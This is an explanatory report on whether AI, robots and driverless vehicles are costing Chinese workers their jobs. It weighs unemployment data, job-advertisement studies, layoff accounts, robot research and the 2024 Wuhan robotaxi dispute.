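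People who have stopped looking for work don't count as unemployed, and it is harder to tell how many there are. According to The Standard's *Quite a job working out statistics*, the Peking University economist Zhang Dandan argued in 2023 that even a youth unemployment rate of 21.3% was too low because it left out many young people. Naoto Saito of the Daiwa Institute of Research, a Japanese think tank, wrote in May 2026 that a growing number of exhausted young Chinese were "lying flat", a popular phrase for giving up on careers, marriage and big purchases.

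Neelkanth Mishra, chief economist at India's Axis Bank, calculates that the share of China's population working or looking for work fell from 58% in 2015 to 54% in 2024. Ageing must explain some of the fall, so these figures can't show how many people have given up looking for work.

Pay can also weaken without affecting unemployment. Da, a driver for the ride-hailing company Didi in Shenzhen, told The Wire China that his income was shrinking as more drivers joined, although he worked 14 hours a day. There is little evidence that pay is falling nationwide. Mishra puts real wage growth at 3% a year, slower than before, and the bureau reports that urban incomes rose 4.2% after inflation in 2025.

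### Applicants and employers

China's job market looks weaker in employer surveys and application counts than in the overall jobless rate. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institute, and the recruitment site Zhaopin counted 59 applications for every job opening in the first ten months of 2025. Global Neighbours reports that competition was fierce for office jobs, while factories and service firms lacked applicants. Some of these applications will have come from the same people applying for many jobs. Deng also applied widely and usually heard back from only a few employers.

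Bloomberg's July article cites two surveys of employers. In the official survey of factory purchasing managers, the employment index has indicated shrinking payrolls since March 2023. The Cheung Kong Graduate School of Business asks mostly private companies about their hiring plans, and its index fell to a nine-month low in June. Bloomberg also reports that the unemployment insurance fund paid out 88.1 billion yuan from January to May, about as much as during the pandemic in 2020. This spending suggests that the job market is not stable, though some of the money goes on retraining.

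Graduates' prospects also got worse. Caixin, a Chinese business magazine, reported in September that a larger share of them were "awaiting employment". People who lost office jobs to AI would have to compete with these graduates for work.

### Causes other than AI

Youth unemployment was already high in 2023, before AI agents could do much office work, so AI can't be the main reason for it. The property slump is a more plausible cause. According to Chatham House's *‘Structural divergence’ in China’s economy exposes a growing problem* (2026), the government decided in 2020 to steer money away from property and towards manufacturing. By June 2026, average property prices in 70 cities were more than 20% below their peak of summer 2021. Property investment fell another 16.2% in the first five months of 2026, according to the bureau. Builders and estate agents such as Da lost their jobs because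 of the slump.

Falling home prices also hurt people who had never worked in property. Homes are Chinese families' main asset, so lower prices made families, who already save a lot, nervous about spending. Retail sales grew just 0.7% in the first half of 2026, according to Chatham House. Shops, restaurants and household services employ many people but depend on Chinese customers.

Exports did very well over the same period, and China's trade surplus of $125 billion in June was its largest ever for a month. Leah Fahy of the consultancy Capital Economics argues that this growth is part of the employment problem. "Industry is less labour-intensive than the rest of the economy," she told The Wire China, so a boom in factories can't make up for weakness elsewhere.

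To illustrate her argument, suppose factories need one worker for each unit of output and services need two. If factory output grows by 10 units and service output shrinks by 6, the economy grows by 4 units. But factories add 10 jobs and services lose 12, so there are 2 fewer jobs overall.

Fan's figures support her. Manufacturing employed 85 million rural migrants in 2025, 1.4 million fewer than ten years earlier. Even a successful exporter like the carmaker BYD cut 100,000 jobs, about 10% of its staff, during a price war in 2025. Automation may have caused some of these cuts, so Fahy's explanation doesn't rule out a role for robots.

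*China’s labour market is on the mend*, a Capital Economics note dated 4 February 2026, reported that the firm's own indicator of the job market had risen above its long-run average, mainly because exporters were hiring. Three weeks later, the Straits Times called the market fragile. The two views are compatible, because an export boom can create jobs but fewer than the same growth in services would. But Fahy says conditions worsened in March, when the overall jobless rate reached 5.4%, its highest in 13 months according to Trading Economics' *China Unemployment Rate*. *China’s youth unemployment rate edges down in May as economic strains persist* (Wu, 2026) reports that the war in Iran then disrupted shipping and raised commodity prices, which hurt business confidence.

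The economy also isn't producing the jobs that graduates trained for. Saito considers this mismatch more serious than "lying flat", and says it also leads many young people to quit the jobs they do find. Private tutoring, finance and online platforms offered graduates good careers until Xi's government cracked down on them.

AI may be making all this worse, but its effect would be hard to separate from the many other causes. Zhaopeng Xing, an economist at the bank ANZ, blames both weak demand and AI. Vincent Chan of the investment adviser Aletheia Capital thinks the weak market of the past year or two "hasn't really included the impact of AI yet".

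### The official view and the sceptics

The government's case for stability is strongest for mid-career workers. Xinhua's *China's job market remains stable, urban unemployment rate continues to fall* (2026) reports that the overall unemployment rate averaged 5.2% in the first ten months of 2026, the same as a year earlier and below the target of around 5.5%. Fu, the statistics bureau's spokesman, attributed the August rise in unemployment to new graduates. He said that factory employment was broadly stable and that hotels, restaurants and IT services were adding jobs, according to Teng's *国家统计局：8月全国城镇不包含在校生16-24岁劳动力失业率18.9%* (2026).

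Officials also point to the target of more than 12 million new urban jobs a year, nearly one for every graduate, but this isn't a target for net growth. The labour ministry counted 12.67 million new urban jobs in 2025, while the number of people working in towns and cities rose by only 1.9 million. Most of the new jobs must have gone to people who replaced someone else or had lost another job.

Sceptics doubt that the overall rate would show a serious downturn. In *Gauging the fallout in China's labour market*, written after the US tariff increases of 2025, Capital Economics expected policymakers to "find ways" to keep the published rate near the target while hiring and wage growth weakened. The evidence here doesn't support a claim that strong. The rate could stay near 5% without any manipulation if workers who lose their jobs start delivering food, go back to their villages or stop looking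 for work. The gloomiest forecasts haven't come true. Xing expected youth unemployment to approach 20% over the summer, and it peaked at 18.9%.

The Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, acknowledged on 25 November that people were complaining online about how hard it was to find work. Zhang Xiaochong's article in the Beijing News explains the gap between the official picture and many people's experience much as Fahy does, saying that high-tech industries grow fast but create fewer jobs than property or services. It also quotes the economist Wang Qing, who expects employment to stay stable, partly because he thinks exports will keep growing by more than 20% until the end of the year.

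## Has AI cost Chinese office workers their jobs?

AI has cost some Chinese office and creative workers their jobs, but nobody knows how many, and the losses haven't visibly raised the national unemployment rate. The large numbers in the news are mostly estimates of what AI could do one day. Journalists have found real layoffs, usually with more than one cause. A few research groups have tried to separate AI's effect on hiring from the weak economy's.

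### Jobs that AI could do

The bank Citi produced the most widely quoted estimate. In Citi's *China's AI-Driven New Economy* (2026), a podcast from April, its chief China economist, Xiangrong Yu, said that about 30% of employment in China is highly exposed to AI, meaning AI could do or change much of the work. Of these exposed jobs, he said, around 70 million could be at risk of displacement, a figure he also gave as about 9.6%. That percentage is a share of all 725 million employed people in China, so about a third of the exposed jobs could be at risk. For workers in their twenties, Citi puts the share at risk at 13.6%, according to The Manila Times' *China Inc deploys 'quiet' layoffs as Beijing promotes AI adoption* (2026).

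Yu didn't say when this might happen, and neither does Citi's article on the subject, *AI Transition* (2026). Seventy million is nearly three times the number of people now unemployed in China's towns and cities. If the jobs disappeared over two years, the pace of Citrini's scenario, China would lose 35 million a year. Over twenty years it would lose 3.5 million a year, which an ageing country could handle far more easily.

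Such estimates also depend on the kind of machine the researchers have in mind. An earlier study by university researchers in Beijing and Hull put 54% of Chinese jobs at high risk in the coming decades, the South China Morning Post reported. The researchers thought work that relies on perception and handling objects was especially easy to replace. Citi considers service jobs and young workers more exposed. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future* roughly calculates that 72% of China's workforce does physical work, compared with 47% in the US. The remaining 28% would be about 200 million people, so AI that can do only desk work threatens a smaller share of workers in China than in the US, but still a huge number.

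Citi also surveyed 1,800 people in China. Nearly 70% used a chatbot every day, but mostly for their own purposes rather than because an employer had introduced it. The bank concluded that little of the predicted displacement had happened, but a consumer survey isn't the best way to find out what employers are doing. The market research firm IDC found that 47.5% of Chinese industrial companies said they used AI models and agents in 2025, up from less than 10% a year earlier.

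### Layoffs in technology and creative work

Fei Zhaojun is a 40-year-old programmer in Beijing whose boss asked him whether AI could soon replace human coders. Two weeks later, the company laid off Fei and about 160 of his colleagues. Chan and Fu (2026) report his story for the Associated Press in *Workers in China worry over being replaced*, and write that Chinese technology giants have cut or restructured tens of thousands of jobs, "partly due to AI". Restructured jobs may still exist, and "partly" means there were other causes too. Even if all of these were layoffs, the workers would make up less than half a percent of China's urban unemployed.

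The Wire China reported in June that China had seen no waves of mass layoffs like those at Meta and Oracle in the US. Chinese companies may be cutting staff more quietly. In a Reuters interview published by The Manila Times, a senior manager at a financial technology company said that every big Chinese technology firm was restructuring and that AI had largely replaced marketing and "front-end" jobs. An engineer at Alibaba's cloud division said AI had begun to reduce staff there and that this would probably continue through small cuts and unfilled vacancies. Neither gave numbers. Chinese companies have legal and political reasons to avoid mass layoffs, so the lack of announcements doesn't show that few people are losing their jobs.

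Workers' own accounts of losing their jobs often contain several causes. *In Depth*, a Caixin report on office work by Sangdan Baimu and Tang, describes an analyst it calls Wu Qiong. She used AI to automate her data reports at her boss's request, and in April her employer closed her 50-person department. The employer, a web developer, had switched to AI but failed to make a profit from it. The cost of running AI models had risen while clients' budgets stayed the same. Wu estimated that the company laid off more than 60% of its staff, and a business in that much trouble might have closed her department even if she had not automated her reports.

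In another of their cases, music streaming platforms dismissed the contractors who sorted songs because managers believed AI could do the work. AI took over none of it, so the platforms' remaining employees had to do the sorting. A music distributor that used to get answers from them in five minutes now waits half a day.

Designers, illustrators and translators have lost income as well as jobs. Li Meng, a visual designer, lost her job at an online healthcare company after eight years. She found that employers now want one person to handle design, video editing, social media and AI images, and offer 5,000 to 8,000 yuan a month for work that used to pay about 10,000. Once an illustrator used AI, his clients demanded faster work at lower fees, and he too was eventually out of a job. The translator Du Qinchun told the Associated Press that pay in his field had fallen by more than half over several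 years.

The clearest evidence of replacement comes from micro-dramas, cheap video series for mobile phones. Chinese media reported that the number of new live-action series fell by about 75% in the first quarter of 2026 from a year earlier, as studios moved to AI-generated actors and sets. Ayase, a 22-year-old producer, told Reuters that her production department had 30 to 40 people before the change. Afterwards, she said, each group had about 10, and only two people still worked on live-action filming. Her company fired her in February. A weak economy might reduce the number of new series, but it wouldn't by itself explain the switch to AI-generated actors.

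Ayase said that even an actor with a few lines costs thousands of yuan a day. Actors hired by the day get fewer bookings when studios stop filming, so they would not be included in a count of layoffs.

Zhaopin's figures show a wider decline in the same kinds of work. In the first quarter of 2026, demand for editors on the recruitment site was down 29% from a year earlier, with drops of 23% for customer service staff and 21% for visual designers. Sangdan Baimu and Tang write that many workers also blame falling company revenue and the slow economy. A company that needs to save money can use AI to keep up its output with fewer people, so a layoff can have both causes.

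Job advertisements for translators fell sharply in 2024 but had begun to recover by 2026, according to Zhaopin's vice president, Li Qiang. Employers now want translators who can also negotiate and look after clients, which Li described as "merging several positions into one."

### Studies of job advertisements

Most of the recent research uses online job advertisements. Researchers rate how much of each occupation's work AI could do, then compare how openings changed in high-rated and low-rated occupations after AI models spread. Suppose openings fall from 100 to 80 in high-rated occupations and from 100 to 90 in low-rated ones. The researchers attribute 10 points of the larger fall to the general slump and the other 10 to AI. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if openings in the two groups would have changed equally without AI.

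He Qin and Li Xinyue (2026), in *生成式人工智能与企业劳动力需求结构分化*, applied it to 7,339 Zhaopin advertisements from 2022 and 2023, comparing those from before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. The number of people sought per advertisement fell by about 13% for each unit of exposure. The fall was 20% in routine occupations, where the work follows set procedures, and 7% in the rest. On their scale, routine office jobs are about 1.5 units more exposed than routine manual jobs, which implies a difference of nearly a fifth between the two.

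This is the most direct evidence that AI has reduced demand for Chinese office workers, but it has serious weaknesses. Only about 1,400 of the advertisements date from before ChatGPT. The study measures how many people each advertisement asks for, so it misses employers who stopped advertising. The timing is a bigger problem, because China abandoned its zero-Covid restrictions in December 2022, the first month of the "after" period. Restaurants, shops and other businesses that serve customers in person could expand again, and much of their work has low exposure to AI. Demand for office workers would probably have fallen relative to demand for these businesses' workers even without ChatGPT.

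A larger study found no such fall. *大语言模型对劳动力需求的影响* (Liao, Guo and Zhao, 2026) used more than 550,000 job advertisements placed by listed companies between January 2022 and March 2024. It compared advertisements from before and after Chinese language models first became available to businesses, in the first quarter of 2023. Exposed occupations' share of advertisements didn't change significantly, but employers became more demanding. For a typical increase in exposure (one standard deviation), they offered about 330 yuan more a month and asked for 0.3 more years of education and 0.1 more years of experience. Listed companies are large and relatively rich, so smaller firms may have behaved differently. Measuring shares also wouldn't reveal a fall in hiring across all occupations.

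In Beijing, by contrast, pay seems to have fallen. *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared neighbourhoods using 5 million job advertisements from 2018 to 2024. After ChatGPT's release, advertised wages fell by about 13% for each standard deviation of exposure to generative AI. The effect didn't shrink when the researchers allowed for the government's crackdown on technology companies, the pandemic and the property slump. But average wages in the most exposed neighbourhoods had peaked in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the estimated effect for 2024 was no longer statistically significant.

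The two findings about pay can both be right. Liao, Guo and Zhao compare occupations in large companies across the country, while the Beijing study compares places, where average pay also changes when different employers start advertising jobs. Neither study supports the claim that AI lowers pay for every worker exposed to it.

Almost all the data in these studies come from 2024 or earlier, before AI agents could complete long office tasks by themselves. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) provide more recent evidence in *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title*, which covers 752.6 million job advertisements from five recruitment platforms. On the two largest platforms, they compared the last quarter of 2023 with January to April 2026 and found that occupations more exposed to AI had lost a substantial share of advertisements relative to less exposed ones. They rate exposure from 0 to 1, with Java programmers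 at about 0.64 and food delivery riders at about 0.15. Based on the average trend, an occupation as exposed as Java programming would lose nearly half its share of advertisements relative to one as exposed as food delivery.

Occupations vary widely around that trend, and exposure accounts for only about 6% of the differences between them. Chen and colleagues found a general shift away from exposed work even when they left out property, construction and software, which had slumps of their own. But they conclude that a downturn in demand would explain the pattern as well as AI does. Employers also hadn't removed exposed tasks from the jobs they still advertised. If AI were taking over part of the work in each occupation, some of those tasks should be disappearing from job descriptions, although employers may be slow to update the descriptions.

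ShanghaiTech's *AI 时代的中国劳动力市场* makes a stronger claim in its summary, which estimates how much hiring was lost to AI after removing the effects of the economy and industry cycles. The full report is more cautious. It describes its evidence as correlation, and its guide for readers says that online job advertisements don't represent national employment. The university's database has the same 65,200 standard entries as the one Chen and colleagues use, so the two studies almost certainly share a source and shouldn't count as independent evidence.

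A study by Peking University and Zhaopin, reported in China Daily (Li, 2025), found that job advertisements fell most between 2022 and 2024 in the occupations most exposed to language models, but this is only a correlation. Fang, Lin and Liu (2026), in *AI and Labor Market Outcomes*, found higher wages in cities with more demand for AI workers, but their data on individual workers stop in 2022. *Toward Sustainable Workforce Development* (2026), which uses data from 67 million job advertisements, links exposure to AI with demand for a wider but shallower range of skills. The combined job Li Meng was offered resembles this pattern, but the study doesn't measure how many jobs exist.

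### New jobs in AI

AI also creates jobs. On the recruitment platform Maimai, new AI-related job advertisements in the "new economy", roughly the technology-heavy industries, rose 789% in the first seven months of 2026, Xinhua reported. AI roles made up 26.2% of openings in these industries in January and February, up from 2.3% a year earlier, according to Caixin's *China’s AI Hiring Boom Reshapes Graduate Job Market* (2026).

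The key number is the 2.3%, which the following example uses as the starting point for a hypothetical platform with 1,000 openings. AI openings rise by about 790% and all others fall by 20%, a slightly smaller drop than Zhaopin recorded for designers and customer service staff.

| Openings | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI jobs | 23 | 205 | +182 |
| Other jobs | 977 | 782 | −195 |
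| Total | 1,000 | 987 | −13 |

AI jobs have multiplied almost ninefold, but there are fewer openings overall than before. People who lost other jobs may not qualify for the new ones.

Some of the growth may also come from labelling ordinary jobs as AI-related. A quarter of the work in these industries is unlikely to have turned into AI work within a year. Employers now expect many ordinary staff to use AI tools, and an advertisement for a product manager could count as AI-related just because it mentions those tools.

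Other platforms show much slower growth. AI job advertisements on Boss Zhipin grew 8.5% in 2023, 36.5% in 2024 and 74.1% in 2025, according to Caixin's April article on graduate hiring, *In Depth* (2026). On Zhaopin, advertisements in the AI sector rose only 3% in the first three quarters of 2025, while the number of applicants rose 39%, according to Caixin's *Beware AI’s ‘Dumbbell Effect’ on Jobs* (2025). Boss Zhipin's figures cover AI jobs and Zhaopin's cover the AI sector, so they aren't directly comparable. PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) reports that Chinese AI advertisements fell sharply in 2023 after a boom in 2021 and 2022. If PwC is right, part of the later growth was a recovery.

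The leading AI companies employ few people. In April, Moonshot had just over 300 employees, MiniMax over 400 and Zhipu over 1,000. New PhDs who can train language models may earn more than 3 million yuan a year ($440,000), but there are few such posts for a graduating class of 12.7 million. Companies outside the AI industry will have to provide most of the new work. On Zhaopin, demand for AI product managers was up 81% in the first quarter of 2026, and demand for AI trainers, who prepare and check the data that models learn from, was up 17%. Du, the translator, now helps train a model to translate, which has brought him more work, at least for now.

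### What workers fear

Many more people worry about AI than have lost work to it. In September 2025, the Tencent Research Institute, part of the Chinese technology company Tencent, surveyed more than 3,000 internet users. Nearly 80% feared that AI would make their professional skills less valuable, and younger people reported more anxiety about work, according to ChinaTalk. In a People's Daily survey the same year, 71.59% of respondents were concerned about "high-quality employment and the impact of AI technology". That wording combines two worries, so someone who couldn't find a good job for reasons unrelated to AI may have agreed.

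Neither survey can show how many jobs AI has replaced. People can be afraid because of a news report or an online joke. ChinaTalk describes one popular joke, a piece of software called colleague.skill that promises to "distill" co-workers so that they stay useful after AI replaces them. In Citi's survey, younger people used AI less than others but felt least secure in their jobs. Their fear may be a sensible guess about junior work, but it probably isn't based on watching AI do their own job.

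People can also fear the technology without opposing it. Most of Citi's respondents expected AI to replace many jobs, though they were more divided about their own. Most also thought it could help people earn more.

### Entry-level hiring

Zhang Dandan, the Peking University economist who thought the 2023 youth unemployment rate was understated, thinks AI has mainly affected hiring. She said in Caixin's *AI Is Freezing Entry-Level Hiring More Than Cutting Jobs* (2026) that companies prefer to freeze or reduce recruitment and keep the staff they have. Many of those who do lose their jobs find another quickly, which helps explain why the overall unemployment rate has stayed stable.

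A small cut in a company's workforce can mean a large cut in graduate hiring. Suppose a company has 100 employees, and each year ten leave and it replaces them with ten graduates. If AI allows 95 people to do the work of 100, the company can hire five graduates instead of ten and dismiss nobody, so its workforce shrinks by 5% while its graduate hiring falls by half.

A 5% fall in sales could have the same result. In both cases the company places half as many advertisements for graduates, and youth unemployment rises while older employees keep their jobs. The company's output stays the same in the first case and falls in the second, but job advertisements don't show this.

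He Qin and Li Xinyue offer the best hint that AI is part of the explanation. In routine occupations, demand fell by about 25% per unit of AI exposure for jobs that required less than a year's experience, with no such fall for jobs that required more. But employers also tend to hire fewer beginners in an ordinary slump, and *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) warns that occupations exposed to AI are often also more sensitive to the economy.

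AI doesn't always favour experienced workers. When one micro-drama company switched to AI, it dismissed Xia Xue, who had already learned to edit AI video. The work had become easier, so the company could hire less experienced people at lower pay.

AI has probably made routine office jobs for beginners scarcer than they would otherwise be, but the Chinese evidence is too weak to say by how much. US researchers can use payroll records, which show employment falling in the occupations most exposed to AI, with young workers affected first. Chen and colleagues write that China largely lacks such sources. In their research review *人工智能技术进步如何影响不平等？* (2026), Li Lixing and Wang Anqi call for better measures of which companies use AI and more work on what happens to their young and junior staff. With such data, researchers could compare companies that use AI with companies that don't, matched by industry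 and sales, to see which ones stopped hiring graduates.

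## What are robots and driverless vehicles doing to Chinese jobs?

Economists have better evidence on factory robots than on office AI because they have followed individual Chinese workers through a robot boom. In the 2010s, people in cities whose industries used more robots were more likely to be out of work. Those who kept their jobs worked longer hours for lower hourly pay, and people with little schooling lost the most. There is little sign so far that driverless taxis and delivery vehicles have eliminated many jobs, but a dispute over robotaxis in the city of Wuhan seems to have changed how Chinese officials think about AI and employment.

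### Industrial robots and humanoids

Most factory automation in China uses industrial robots, which are programmable machines, usually arms, that weld, assemble or move parts. In *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association, reports that China installed 354,000 of them in 2025, 20% more than the year before. Popa (2026), in *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'*, puts the world total at 603,000. China's share was therefore 59%, so The Straits Times was right that China adds more factory robots each year than the rest of the world combined.

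The same isn't true of the robots already in use. China had 2,027,000 in 2024, according to the IFR's *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025). Even if factories had retired none of them in 2025, new machines would have raised the total to only 2.38 million, a little under half of the 5 million in use worldwide.

Electronics firms installed 96,400 robots in 2025, more than any other industry. Carmakers installed a record 78,900, up 38%. But installations fell by 37% in the food and drink industry and by 92% in textiles.

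The federation expects the Chinese market to grow by 5–10% a year until 2029, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). At that pace, China would install between 430,000 and 520,000 robots in 2029. The federation attributes this growth partly to labour shortages in an ageing country, but its members include robot makers and its president is also a vice president at Teradyne Robotics, so it has an interest in presenting robots as filling vacancies. Its counts are more trustworthy than this explanation, and economists who find that robots destroy jobs use the same data.

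Humanoids like those at the gala are still rare. Chinese factories installed 27 industrial robots for each of the roughly 13,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in 2025. Morgan Stanley expects humanoid sales in China to more than double to 28,000 in 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *Kung fu, backflips and bots* (2026). If all 28,000 went to factories and each replaced two people by working two shifts, they would replace 56,000 workers, less than 0.1% of the 85 million rural migrants in manufacturing.

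Price probably isn't what holds humanoids back. Unitree advertises its G1 from $13,500, or about 90,000 yuan, which is eighteen months' pay for someone who earns 5,000 yuan a month. If a machine at that price could do an ordinary factory job, manufacturers would want far more than 28,000. Galbot's chores at the gala didn't test speed or reliability over a whole shift. Reyk Knuhtsen, an analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis, expects humanoids to find more uses in factories and warehouses as their dexterity approaches a human's. In 2026 they are a very small threat to factory workers, though they could become a larger one.

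### Workers in cities with more robots

The most detailed study of Chinese workers is *How Do Workers Adjust to Robots?* by Giuntella, Lu and Wang (2024). The study uses the China Family Panel Studies, a Peking University survey that returns to the same people every two years. It follows 7,098 employees outside farming, aged 16 to 59 in 2010, until 2016. Robots were rare in China before that period and spread quickly during it.

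The survey doesn't record how many robots each person works beside, so the economists estimated how exposed each city was:

exposure = sum over all industries of (industry's share of the city's jobs in 2000 × robots per 1,000 workers in that industry nationwide)

As an invented example, suppose carmaking has 20 robots per 1,000 workers and textiles have 1. A city with 30% of its jobs in carmaking and 10% in textiles has an exposure of 0.3 × 20 + 0.1 × 1 = 6.1. A city with 5% in carmaking and 35% in textiles has an exposure of 1.35. As carmakers buy more robots, exposure rises much faster in the first city, and the economists can check whether its workers do worse.

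Chinese industries may also buy robots for reasons that themselves affect jobs, such as rising wages or a boom in orders. To account for this, Giuntella and his co-authors used only the part of the increase in robots they could predict from robot use in the same industries in nine European countries. If German and Italian carmakers are buying more robots too, the likely cause is better robots rather than events in a Chinese city.

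For a typical difference in exposure (one standard deviation), the chance of having a job fell by 5.4 percentage points, from an average of 81%. Most of these people were looking for work, and a smaller number may have left the labour force. Older and less educated workers were hit harder:

| Group | Change in the chance of having a job |
|---|---|
| All workers | −5.4 points |
| Middle school or less | −7.2 points |
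| Ages 16–24 | −3.7 points |
| Ages 25–44 | −4.1 points |
| Ages 45–59 | −6.9 points |

Workers with at least three years of college had no significant losses. Men lost more than women, in both jobs and hourly pay.

Among people who kept their jobs, hourly earnings fell by 7.8% and working time rose by 8%, or about 18 hours a month, so annual earnings hardly changed. Income statistics might therefore not show the harm to these workers, who worked about two extra days a month for almost the same pay.

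Young workers responded by learning new skills. In the most exposed cities, 16- to 24-year-olds were 4.2 points more likely to take technical courses, but workers over 45 were no more likely to. Some older workers retired early instead. Early retirement rose by about half, but from only 0.4% of workers, so it explains little of the fall in employment. An earlier version of the study also found that families took on more debt, according to The Register's *Industrial Robots in China Push People Out of Jobs, Slash Wages*.

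Robots did the most harm to workers near retirement who had little education. The pattern for office AI is nearly the reverse, since it seems to hurt beginners with degrees by reducing entry-level hiring. If China adopts both technologies quickly, graduates may struggle to find a first job while their parents struggle to stay employed.

The result for jobs is more certain than the result for pay. Earnings data are missing for many people in 2016, so the pay analysis stops in 2014. In that smaller sample, the European figures predict Chinese robot use much less well. The economists still found job losses after accounting for trade and foreign investment, and after leaving out electronics or carmaking.

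But a comparison of cities can't show how many jobs the whole country has lost to robots, because it misses any benefit that all the cities share. Suppose robots destroy six jobs per hundred in one city and one per hundred in another, while cheaper goods create three per hundred in both. The first city loses three jobs per hundred overall and the second gains two. The comparison correctly finds a gap of five, but the average loss across the two cities is only half a job per hundred.

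*How Do Workers Adjust to Robots?* mentions that the electronics manufacturer Foxconn replaced more than 400,000 jobs with robots between 2012 and 2016, and that Zhejiang province replaced two million workers between 2013 and 2015. Neither figure measures how many of those people moved to other work.

### Companies that buy robots

Studies of individual companies often find that robots increase employment. *The cause and consequence of robot adoption in China* (Freeman, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tracked firms that imported robots between 2001 and 2012, when China bought more than 80% of its robots abroad. Rising minimum wages encouraged firms to adopt robots, and those that did became more productive, paid higher average wages and employed more people.

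Yet an earlier version of the paper, *Minimum Wages and the Rise of Firms' Robot Adoption in China*, estimated that one robot replaces about 15 workers. Both findings can be true, because a robot that does the work of several people makes the company's products cheaper, so the company sells more and needs more workers for the tasks the robot can't do.

But some of those sales come from competitors, and the firms with robots did gain market share. For example, two companies might each have 100 employees. One buys robots, wins customers and grows to 110, while the other loses customers and shrinks to 80. A study of companies that buy robots would find a 10% rise in employment, although the two together have lost 10 jobs. A study of cities would include the second company if it was nearby. This may be why Freeman and Giuntella seem to disagree.

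The figure of 15 workers per robot also does not fit today's robots. At that rate, the 354,000 robots installed in 2025 would have eliminated 5.3 million jobs in one year, but the number of rural migrants in manufacturing fell by only 1.4 million in ten years. Many new robots replace old ones, and the companies that buy them often expand.

More recent research differs on the total effect. Xiao Ting, Chen Zhouyong and He Xiaogang found that cheaper robots raised employment in companies and in whole provinces between 2015 and 2023, according to a summary by Jiangxi University of Finance and Economics. The provincial result matters because it should include companies that lost customers, at least those in the same province. But company employment rose by only 0.008% for each 1% fall in robot prices, so if prices halved, a company with 1,000 employees would hire five or six more people.

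Zhang and Gui (2026), in *The Impact of Industrial Robot Adoption on Labor Force Structure*, found the opposite at listed manufacturers between 2011 and 2019, where robots replaced more jobs than they created. New work went mainly to high-skilled and low-skilled employees, which economists call polarisation because the middle shrinks. In Giuntella's result, by contrast, the least educated lost most. The two results may differ because a listed company can keep its cleaners and packers while the least educated people elsewhere in the city lose their jobs.

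Robots can also protect jobs when a company is in trouble for other reasons. In a draft paper, *Can Robotization Save Jobs from Slowbalization?*, Ma, Yu and Zhang (2025) studied the slump in Chinese export growth between 2010 and 2016. Places that started with more robots lost slightly fewer jobs to the slump, because their companies sold more within China. The difference between places with many robots and places with few was about 0.16 percentage points. They measured only whether robots reduced job losses from the slump, so their result doesn't contradict the finding that robots reduced employment in the same years.

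Researchers agree more about who benefits. Xiao and his co-authors found the most favourable effect on total employment, but even in their study robots reduced production-line jobs while adding technical and sales positions. Ma and colleagues found that companies hired more managers with degrees. A welder whose job disappears is unlikely to get any of these jobs, even if the company is growing.

Workers who keep their jobs may be physically better off. VoxChina's *Robots as Guardians* reports fewer workplace injuries in cities with more robots, almost entirely because existing jobs became safer. *Pain or Anxiety?*, a 2023 study of manufacturing workers, also found physical benefits but more mental strain, and its evidence suggests that fear of replacement was one cause.

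### Robots that use AI

Most of these studies cover robots that repeated programmed movements. China's five-year plan for 2026–2030 now directs AI research towards physical uses, with robots as a main source of growth, according to the IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). The IFR also expects AI, better cameras and better sensors to let robots do more kinds of work, and easier programming to make them affordable for new customers.

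A programmed arm needs each part to arrive in the same place. A robot that can recognise parts and adjust its grip could sort mixed goods or make small batches of different products, so it could be used in workplaces where earlier robots were not. Since most Chinese workers do physical work, capable robots would threaten many more people's jobs than software that automates desk work does. However, much of this physical work is in kitchens, on building sites and in other places where machines are harder to use than in factories.

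Easier programming may also remove some of the jobs that robots used to create. If a factory's own staff can teach a robot a new task by demonstrating it, the factory needs fewer specialists. That would make the technical jobs in Xiao's study less secure than they were before 2023.

The studies are a reasonable guide to which workers lose out first, since machines still start with routine production work. They don't reliably show how many will lose out, because the results for 2010–2016 come from a period when China had far fewer robots and its economy was growing faster, so displaced workers had a better chance of finding other work.

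### The Wuhan robotaxis

In 2024, the Chinese technology company Baidu was expanding its driverless taxi service, Apollo Go, in Wuhan, a large city in central China. The service's Chinese name translates as "Radish Run". Wuhan's taxi drivers had already been losing customers to ride-hailing apps for years.

In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, describes a letter from a Wuhan taxi company. The letter, published in late June 2024, was about the company's shrinking profits and its drivers' falling incomes. In it, the taxi company accused technology companies of "snatching the rice bowls" of drivers, a Chinese expression for taking away someone's livelihood. The letter was more about ride-hailing apps than robotaxis, but the passages on robotaxis caused an argument online.

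About two weeks later, a Baidu robotaxi hit a jaywalking pedestrian, who wasn't badly hurt. People disagreed over who was to blame, but the discussion of stolen "rice bowls", or livelihoods, still grew into one of the top subjects on Chinese social media.

The authorities then stopped approving new Baidu vehicles and the service's expansion to more cities for several months in the second half of 2024, according to *The Political Limits of China's AI Diffusion Ambitions* (Scanlon, 2026). Ruby Scanlon, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security in Washington, treats the freeze as a concession to drivers, who had petitioned the city to restrict the service. That is plausible, but a robotaxi had just hit someone, so regulators may also have had safety reasons.

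Sheehan also heard a more dramatic version, in which taxi drivers organised a "strike" against the robotaxis by repeatedly ordering rides and cancelling them at the last minute until the system was almost paralysed. He searched online and found no record of this. It may have been a rumour or a misunderstanding, or censors may have removed the evidence, though he thinks such thorough censorship would be unusual. ChinaTalk mentions scattered protests by drivers in the industry, "or something at least close to them", but this doesn't confirm the strike.

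Several influential people in Chinese AI policy independently told Sheehan that Wuhan had changed official thinking about AI and jobs. He finds the reaction out of proportion to the event and suggests why. Senior officials had lived through more than four decades in which new technology and upheaval made most Chinese people richer, so they probably expected AI to do the same. In Wuhan they saw public anger about a specific machine and a specific group of workers. The Communist Party watches online anger closely and worries even more about workers acting together, which is partly why Sheehan takes the strike story seriously.

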